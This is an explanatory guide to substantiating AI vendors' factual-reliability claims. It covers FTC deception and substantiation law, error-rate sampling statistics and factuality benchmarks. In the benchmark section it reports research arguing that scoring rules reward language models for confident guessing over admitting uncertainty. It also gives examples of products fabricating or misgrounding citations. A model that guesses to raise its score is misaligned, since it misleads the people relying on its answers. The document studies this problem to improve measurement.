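# How Vendors Can Support Claims About an AI Product's Factual Reliability

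## What a reliability claim says and what evidence the law expects

Language models write text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on what they learned from a very large body of writing. Their prose is just as fluent when it is wrong, so a hospital, law firm or government agency buying a product built on one will want to know how often it is wrong. A reliability claim is a vendor's statement about how often the product's factual statements are correct, wrong or unsupported. Such claims appear in advertisements, sales presentations, contracts and regulatory filings. American law expects a seller to have evidence for an advertised claim before making it. How much evidence the seller needs depends partly on how buyers will understand the claim, which is often harder to determine than the number in it.

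When the legal publisher LexisNexis launched its research assistant Lexis+ AI in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations." Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy for a tool that judged whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 for its software, which drafts clinical notes.

The LexisNexis promise covers links. "Our promise is not perfection," wrote the company's product manager, Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, and lawyers still have no figure for how often a linked case fails to support the sentence that cites it. Workado's 98 percent claim needs to specify the kind of text it applies to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed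 Consent Order* (2025) that the tool ran on a model tuned for academic writing, while customers gave it marketing copy. Readers of Pieces' "one in 100,000" claim cannot tell whether the 100,000 are sentences, notes or patients, or who decided which errors were severe. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same figure with "critical" in place of "severe."

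### The parts of a claim

A reliability claim has a definite meaning only when the vendor has settled:

- the product and its version, since vendors swap models and rewrite instructions between releases;
- the task and the users, since a tool that does well on exam questions may do worse on a busy lawyer's half-formed one;
- what counts as an error;
- how severe an error must be to enter the count, since a misspelled street and a wrong drug dose are both errors;
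- the unit, such as statements, answers, documents or patients;
- the grader, meaning the person or model that decides whether an output is correct;
- the period over which the vendor collected the outputs;
- the uncertainty, meaning how far the true rate could lie from the measured one.

An error rate can change by a factor of a hundred or more depending on whether the vendor counts errors per statement, per document or per patient file. If each statement has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a document of *n* statements contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose one statement in a thousand is wrong and a clinical note holds 40 statements. About 4 percent of notes then contain an error, and a patient whose stay produces five such notes has an 18 percent chance of an error somewhere in the file. A vendor could therefore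 report either 0.1 percent or 18 percent for the same product. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the 4 and 18 percent figures.

### Kinds of error

Suppose a hospital's software summarizes a patient's record that lists a penicillin allergy and a daily dose of 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the summary gives the dose as 10 mg, it contains a factual error, which is any false statement, whatever its cause. If it describes a chest X-ray that nobody took, that is a fabrication, the invention of something that does not exist. If it reports the allergy correctly but cites a surgical report that never mentions allergies, that is misgrounding, which means citing a real source for a statement the source does not support. Leaving out the allergy is an omission, even if every sentence in the summary is true. If the software replies "the record does not give the patient's weight",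 it has abstained.

Vendors use "hallucination" more than any other term, and its meaning is the least stable. Broadly, it means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as "the patient had a stroke in 2019" when nothing in the record suggests one. Researchers do not agree even on this definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of those papers' first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. The distinction matters to buyers because "I am not sure, but perhaps 10 mg" gives a nurse a reason to check the dose that "10 mg" alone does not. A vendor that leaves hedged answers out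 of its error count will also report a lower rate than one that includes them.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on what the grader takes to be true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone studying summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone studying general question answering would not. According to the paper, every test assumes a reference for what is true, a limit on what the model could see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning until the vendor states those assumptions. For example, if a hospital record still lists a drug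 that the patient stopped taking last month, a summary that repeats it is correct when checked against the record but wrong when checked against what the patient now takes.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition of hallucination for legal products. It counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect, or if it is correct but misgrounded, meaning that its citations don't support it. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct and would be grounded by a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, but misgrounded by one to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case. A correct answer without citations counts only as incomplete. Vendors have used the word more narrowly. The paper reports that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only the invention of a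 case, statute or regulation, while another defined hallucinations as responses that are "completely false," which would seem to exclude an answer with one false sentence in ten.

In a hypothetical test, a vendor asks its product 100 legal questions. The product abstains on 12 and answers 80 correctly with sound citations. Three more answers are correct but misgrounded. The other five each contain a false statement, and one of them relies on a case that does not exist.

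| What the vendor counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated cases, per question | 1 ÷ 100 | 1% |
| Answers with a false statement, per question | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
| False or misgrounded answers, per question | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| False or misgrounded answers, per answer given | 8 ÷ 88 | 9.1% |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that 99 percent of responses contained no invented cases, and a competitor could truthfully say that a fifth of the questions got no answer a lawyer could safely use.

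### Why a model's score is not the product's score

Vendors often respond to concerns about invented facts by pointing to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from its training. The software first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It searches a database for documents whose embeddings are similar to the question's, filters them, and gives the remaining passages to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with citations. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, because a model asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education* can read the date from the record instead of recalling it.

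Each step can go wrong. The search may return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model may rely on its training instead of the retrieved passage. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it answered wrongly, citing a real case by a different judge. They suggest this was likely because the order in that case repeatedly used the word "judge" and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

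The deployed product includes the model, retrieval, prompts, filters and interface that the customer uses, and it has its own error rate. At launch, LexisNexis described Lexis+ AI as using several models, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, along with its own search technology and a citation checker. GPT-4's score on a test would have been evidence about only one of those components. Even the wording a product adds to the user's question can matter. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and settings, and found that some wrong answers became correct under another phrasing while others stayed wrong throughout. A good product may therefore make fewer errors than its model, but a product may also make more, including new kinds of errors such as misreading a document that the model would not have seen on its own.

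### The advertising rule

In the United States, advertised claims fall under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances on a material point, even if it hasn't yet misled anyone.

A claim can be express or implied. "98 percent accurate" is an express claim. It may also imply that the figure holds for the buyer's own kind of work and that the seller tested the same product it is selling. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If reasonable buyers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one, even if the claim is true in a narrow technical sense. General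 marketing may also imply a claim about reliability. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a draft FTC statement treats AI companies' general marketing as a promise of the most reliable answer they can give.

The FTC also considers the audience, so it judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This can help a vendor, since a specialist may understand a limitation that a layperson would miss. It can also hurt the vendor, because a lawyer who reads "citation" expects an authority that supports the point.

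A claim is material if it is likely to affect a buyer's choice or conduct, which will seldom be in doubt. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. The rule does not cover puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. "The assistant every lawyer dreams of" is probably safe, but a percentage is not puffery, because a buyer can reasonably suppose that somebody measured it. Vague praise can also lose its protection when it appears alongside grossly exaggerated claims, as when the FTC declined to excuse "electronic miracle" in an advertisement for a television antenna.

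A claim can also break the rule by lacking support. In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) reasoned that an objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. A seller must therefore have a reasonable basis before making the claim, and a seller without one violates Section 5 even if later tests confirm the claim. The agency will consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, judging the quality of the earlier evidence, and setting the scope of an order. It concedes that a complaint is often inappropriate once a claim has proved true.

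To decide how much evidence makes a reasonable basis for a claim, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. For software that drafts clinical notes, the harm from a wrong dose is a reason to require a great deal of evidence, while the cost of having physicians check notes by hand is a reason to require somewhat less. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024) says expert opinion typically carries the most weight. This factor is hard to apply to AI products because experts have yet to agree on a standard test. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), advised clients that the standards of proof for AI performance claims were still developing.

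A seller that advertises a level of support for its claim, for example by writing "tests prove" or "studies show", must have at least that level of support, even if the six factors would require less.

FTC orders use the phrase "competent and reliable evidence" for adequate proof. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado, issued in August 2025, defines it as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be "sufficient in quality, quantity, and timeliness," and the company must have that evidence each time it repeats the claim. Workado must also keep its test data, any records of how it kept test material out of the training data, its reasons for thinking the test data suited the expected uses, and any results that contradict the claim.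 The order binds only Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it is a fair indication of what FTC staff would ask another vendor to produce.

### Buyers, regulators and government customers

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A hospital that feels misled must look to other law, under which a missing test file is usually not enough to win a case. To win damages for misrepresentation, the hospital generally has to show that the vendor made a false statement of material fact and that the hospital was harmed by reasonably relying on it. A specific promise about performance can also become an express warranty. The vendor's honest belief is no defense to a breach of that warranty, though many contracts disclaim or narrow such promises.

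Liability for false statements to the government depends more on what the vendor knew. It is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency, and that can include an error rate in a regulatory filing. When the government is the customer, it can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act if the vendor knowingly used a material falsehood to get paid. In that Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a vendor that wins a federal contract with an error rate it never measured is in a weak position.

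### One claim worked through

Imagine that in January a vendor advertises to law firms: "Tests show that our research assistant answers 98 percent of legal questions accurately." The only evidence it has on file is a report from the model's developer that the model by itself correctly answered 98 percent of a set of multiple-choice bar exam questions.

The claim is express, numerical and about the product's central function, so it is material and a court is unlikely to call it puffery. A reasonable lawyer would take it to describe how the assistant being sold answers the open-ended research questions lawyers ask, and would probably assume that an accurate answer cites authorities that support it. Because the claim says "tests show", the vendor must have tests of that performance. Its test covers only a component of the product, on a different task, with no citations to grade. Magesh and colleagues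 wrote their own open-ended questions because multiple-choice scores do not capture the risks of everyday legal use, and the FTC could call experts to make the same point. A footnote reading "based on model benchmark results" would probably not stop the headline from being misleading.

The vendor has no reasonable basis for the 98 percent claim, whether or not the figure is true. If it tests the assistant properly in March and gets 98 percent, the January advertisement was still unlawful, though the FTC might well take no action. A law firm that sued for misrepresentation before the March test would have to prove the figure false. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in June and keeps running the advertisement, it needs grounds for thinking the March result still holds.

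## How many outputs must be checked to support an error rate

Vendors can't afford to have experts check everything their products write, so they check a sample and use its error rate to estimate the rate in everything their customers receive. Miller (2024) gives the usual justification in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger population of questions, the score on the test estimates the score on that population, and the tester can calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

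*New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Customers ask their own questions, so they need to know generalized accuracy. Estimates of it are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the test. NIST analyzed 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

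All of this assumes that the vendor sampled at random from the kind of use its claims cover. If its sales staff picked the questions, a larger sample will not correct the selection bias.

### Samples with no errors

Suppose a vendor checks *n* outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

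Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. A vendor that finds no errors in 500 outputs can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below 0.6 percent, but not a rate of zero.

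Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate of "fewer than one in 100,000". To support that figure, a vendor would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding an error. If it found one error, it would have to check about 470,000 in all.

| Claimed error rate | Outputs to check if none is wrong | Outputs to check if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
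| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Whether anyone could check 300,000 outputs depends on what counts as one output. A physician who spends five minutes on each clinical note would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years, to check 300,000 notes. If the claim is about statements, and each note contains 40 of them, the physician would need to check only 7,500 notes, which would take about four months.

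The 95 percent confidence level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a more general formula that works at other levels. At 99 percent, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.

The quality of the checking matters as much as the number of checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a reviewer notices only half of a product's errors, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. An output does not count as checked just because nobody complained about it. Drug regulators have faced the same problem with side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends the rule of three for estimating how common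 such effects are, and advises against using the rate at which doctors and patients happen to report them.

### Samples with some errors

Now suppose the vendor finds 4 errors in 500 outputs, a rate of 0.8 percent. The Wilson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval by keeping every possible true rate *p* that satisfies:

|0.008 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true one. The interval runs from 0.3 to 2.0 percent. If the vendor drew many such samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The vendor can therefore publish "0.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.0)", but it cannot support a claim of "less than 1 percent". If the observed rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the vendor would have to check about 9,500 outputs before the whole interval fell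 below 1 percent.

Miller recommends a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate. The formula works well for a score of 65 or 85 percent on a test with many questions, but badly when errors are rare. For 4 errors in 500 it gives an interval of 0.02 to 1.6 percent, and for no errors in 500 it gives zero to zero. Vendors that advertise very low error rates should use the Wilson interval or another method designed for small counts.

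Supporting a claim to be more accurate than a rival requires checking even more outputs. If one product has an error rate of 1 percent and the other 2 percent, a tester needs about 2,300 outputs from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Giving both products the same questions usually lowers that number, because they tend to get the same questions wrong and the tester can analyze the difference on each question. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Miller also gives a hypothetical example in which one model scores higher than another on two of three tests, but the only statistically significant difference is on the third, where it scores lower.

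### Errors that occur together

If 1 percent of statements are wrong and errors are independent, 16.5 percent of answers with 18 statements contain at least one error. If errors cluster, the figure can fall as low as 1 percent, when every statement in one answer out of 100 is wrong and the other 99 answers have no errors. The highest possible figure is 18 percent, when no answer contains more than one error. A vendor that knows only its statement error rate cannot tell where its product falls between 1 and 18 percent, and has to count the answers that contain an error.

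An improvement can also look larger when measured per claim than per response. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, describes a test on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain an error. This is not surprising, since a response with three errors still counts as wrong after the model has fixed two of them. The size of an improvement also depends on which model is the baseline, and The Next Web (2026) pointed out that OpenAI used GPT-5.2 rather than the more recent GPT-5.3.

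Confidence intervals get wider when questions come in related groups, or clusters. DROP, a reading test, has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller accounts for this with a clustered standard error. The formula starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of answers about the same passage. The term is positive when both answers score above average or both score below it. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 9,600 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so a vendor has to calculate the correction from its own data.

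The same problem affects the physician who checks 300,000 statements in 7,500 notes. If the statements in each note were always all right or all wrong together, the physician would have only 7,500 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 3/7,500, or 40 per 100,000 instead of 1. For real notes, the bound falls somewhere between the two, so a vendor that advertises a rate per statement should also publish the number of notes checked.

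Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question may get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating the questions averages out this randomness but does not add new questions. In Miller's example of a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking 500 questions ten times each produces 5,000 answers but only the precision of 1,250 separate questions asked once each.

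Repeating questions helps more on some tasks than on others. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent: solving word problems about tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the individual table problems, so repeating the logic questions would have been more useful. A vendor could also reduce the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature" setting. Miller advises against doing this just to get a tighter estimate, because it changes the model's behavior. If customers use the product at the normal setting, the vendor should test it at that setting.

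### The choice of denominator

A product that extracts clauses from contracts can extract a clause incorrectly, report one that does not exist, or miss one. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on this task. Each model read 510 commercial contracts three times and looked for 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and non-compete terms. Experts had already marked the clauses in each contract, and a fifth model judged whether the extracted text matched what they had marked.

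| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content, as a share of real clauses found | 50.9% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 56.5% |
| Wrong content or nonexistent, as a share of all clauses reported | 65.5% | 62.4% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Missed, as a share of clauses present | 4.5% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Found with correct content, as a share of clauses present | 46.9% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 35.7% |

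Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest error rate when only the real clauses it found are counted, and the highest when all the clauses it reported are counted. Based on the published rates, the clause was present in about 322 of every 1,000 checks. Gemini found about 307 of these and got the content of 156 wrong, or 51 percent. It also reported about 130 clauses that did not exist. Counting those as errors too gives 286 errors in 437 reported clauses, or 65 percent. Llama 3.3 reported only about 52 nonexistent clauses, but it missed 58 real ones, while Gemini missed 15.

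Which measure matters depends on how the customer works. If a firm's lawyers check every extracted clause against the contract, they will catch the nonexistent ones, though this takes time, but they may never notice a missing one. Gemini is probably the better choice for that firm, even though a competitor could truthfully advertise that a smaller share of what its product reports is wrong.

Averages over clause types also hide differences. All four models got the content of 65 to 74 percent of numeric and obligation clauses wrong, but only 29 to 35 percent of clauses about dates and durations. Llama was the most accurate at deciding whether a clause was present, at 89 percent, but it missed more than half of the numeric clauses, including liability caps, and extracted only 12 percent of them correctly. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 both had error rates of about 52 percent, but GPT-5.2 more often added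 conditions that were not in the contract, while Qwen3 more often left out conditions that were in it.

The rates deserve caution. The model that judged the answers counted any lost exception as an error, and no human experts checked its judgments. The test produced 249,252 results, but they all came from the same 510 contracts, so they are far from independent. Qwen3 also failed to complete 58 contracts in at least one run, and it never completed five of them. Leaving out contracts that a product cannot process makes its error rate look lower if it would also have misread them.

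### Severity

Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in 500 outputs and classify 4 of them as severe. The vendor can report an error rate of 4 percent or a severe error rate of 0.8 percent. The severe error rate is less certain relative to its size. The Wilson interval for all errors runs from 2.6 to 6.1 percent, so its upper end is a little over twice its lower end. For severe errors, the upper end is more than six times the lower end.

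An error rate that counts only serious errors often also counts responses instead of claims, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives two error rates for the model gpt-5-thinking. It got 4.5 percent of claims wrong, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one *major* wrong claim. The average response had 7.2 correct claims, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent and every error counted, about 29 percent of responses would contain one. The reported rate may be lower partly because errors cluster in the same responses and partly because minor errors are left out, but a reader cannot work out how much each contributes. Compared with the earlier model o3, gpt-5-thinking reduced wrong claims by 65 percent and responses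 with a major error by 78 percent, so the choice of measure also affects the advertised improvement.

OpenAI's next reports show how hard such figures are to compare. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reported that 93.9 percent of the model's answers with web search were free of errors, an error rate of 6.1 percent. On the same day, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave a "hallucination rate" below 1 percent in five fields, including law and finance. Both can be true because error rates per claim are far lower than rates per response, as the launch announcement noted. By August 2026, OpenAI was counting responses with any factual error, not just a major one, so its new response rates are not comparable with the old ones.

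A vendor that wants to report severe errors should write down what counts as severe before anyone checks the outputs. Otherwise, reviewers who know what the company hopes to advertise may find reasons to call an embarrassing error minor. The vendor should also publish the total number of errors, so that a hospital that disagrees about what is minor can see how many were left out.

### A different mix of questions

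An error rate depends on the mix of questions and on the setup, including whether the model can search the web. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows gpt-5-thinking making errors in 0.7 to 1.0 percent of claims on three public question sets, and in 4.5 percent on real ChatGPT conversations. Without web search, the same model got 1.1 to 3.7 percent of claims wrong on the public sets, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

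If a vendor publishes its results by type of question, a buyer can adjust them to its own use. For example, a vendor might test a legal research assistant on 1,000 questions, most of which ask it to look up a statute. A law firm that expects to use the assistant mainly for comparing cases could adjust the results to reflect that.

| Type of question | Errors in the test | Error rate | Share of the test | Share of the firm's use |
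|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a statute | 8 of 800 | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Comparing several cases | 20 of 200 | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The vendor's overall error rate is 28 ÷ 1,000, or 2.8 percent. The firm draws 40 percent of its questions from the type with a 1 percent error rate and 60 percent from the type with a 10 percent error rate, so it should expect an overall rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4 percent. To find the standard error of this estimate, the firm multiplies the variance of each type's error rate by the square of that type's share of its use, adds the results, and takes the square root. The 95 percent interval is about 3.9 to 8.9 percent. This is much wider than the vendor's interval of 1.8 to 3.8 percent because the firm's estimate depends mostly on the 200 questions of the second type.

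Re-weighting works only if the firm's questions of each type are about as hard as the vendor's. It also cannot provide an error rate for a type that the vendor never tested. If a tenth of the firm's questions concerned foreign law, which the vendor had not tested, and the rest kept the same proportions, the tested types would contribute 5.8 percentage points to the firm's overall error rate. Foreign law could add anything from zero to ten points, so the overall rate could lie between 5.8 and 15.8 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

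### New versions and new users

A sample describes the product as it was when the vendor collected the outputs, and the product can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, while its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. A vendor's test records therefore need to include the exact version and date.

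The same document shows why a vendor cannot simply adjust an old error rate by a model developer's announced improvement. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna reduced factual error rates by more than 60 percent on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but by only about 30 percent on two other sets of prompts. OpenAI chose all these prompts because models were likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the results do not represent ordinary use. The error rate in a hospital's notes might fall by more than either figure, by less, or not at all.

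The way people use a product can change while the software stays the same. Lawyers who come to trust an assistant may give it harder questions, and a hospital may extend a note-writing product from general medicine to pediatrics. The vendor can re-weight its test results to account for a shift among question types it has already tested, but it would need a new sample for pediatrics. NIST researchers argued in a March 2026 report that testing before deployment is valuable but that organizations increasingly need to monitor AI systems in use too.

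Vendors can at least test a new version on recent questions before releasing it. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label replies that broke its content rules. It estimated that 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual record. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior and that users' conversations change over time.

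A vendor could check a new version of its product for factual errors by running a random sample of last month's questions through it and having experts review the answers. To keep advertising an error rate below 1 percent, the vendor needs at least 300 reviewed answers, all of them correct.

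## What factuality benchmarks can and cannot support

Expert review of a product's own answers is slow and expensive, so vendors often cite a benchmark instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and software can run and grade most benchmarks. Because every model gets the same questions, benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a product is wrong in a particular hospital or law firm.

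### Short questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer. One asks for the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions were hard for the models of the time, and both GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50 percent. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short questions also improves on long answers, which can contain dozens of claims, and a vendor of software that drafts clinical notes would need to know whether it does.

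SimpleQA's answer key also contained mistakes, and many of the benchmark's questions were nearly the same. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and scored the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at each stage. Its score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed ambiguous questions, corrected answers and accepted a range for numerical ones. It then fell to 55.6 when they dropped questions that all the leading models got right.

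These scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose one model gets 100 of 200 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 80. A second model answers all 200 and gets 125 right and 75 wrong. Both have an F1 score of 62.5, although the second model gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

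### Answers checked against a document

Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request, and instructs it to answer only from the document. Language models then judge the responses. They first reject those that do not address the request, since a model could otherwise do well by saying very little, and then check whether the document supports everything in the response. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a narrower test in which models summarize articles. Its detector flags summaries containing anything the article does not support, and Vectara publishes the share of flagged summaries as a "hallucination rate".

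Both tests are closer to what a RAG product does than trivia questions are. But neither would catch an outdated drug copied from a patient's record. Vectara's test checks only for unsupported content, so it would also miss an omitted allergy. New models may also have no score. CodingFleet, a software vendor's blog, listed ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8, that were still missing from Vectara's new dataset in May 2026.

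### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

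The paper also explains why models make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. The paper predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but this would lower its score on most benchmarks.

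Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 percent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

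"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that popular benchmarks penalize wrong answers, because one more specialized hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing. The paper acknowledges that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies by use. The proposed scoring also treats all errors as equally bad and gives no separate credit for a hedged answer such as "probably 10 mg, but check." Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper does not test whether new scoring rules would make models hallucinate less.

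### A test that penalizes wrong answers

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that applies a penalty of this kind. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their software generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business, and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The models being tested have no search tools or documents and are told to answer only if confident. A grading model marks each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct.

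Artificial Analysis publishes three measures:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all questions that the model did not get fully right.
- The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. A hallucination rate of 70 percent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70 percent of the time instead of abstaining or answering partly. This is easy to misread as meaning that 70 percent of all its answers are false.

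The cautious and bold models from the earlier example rank differently on each measure:

| Measure | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 100, 20, 80 | 125, 75, 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 62.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| F1 score | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |

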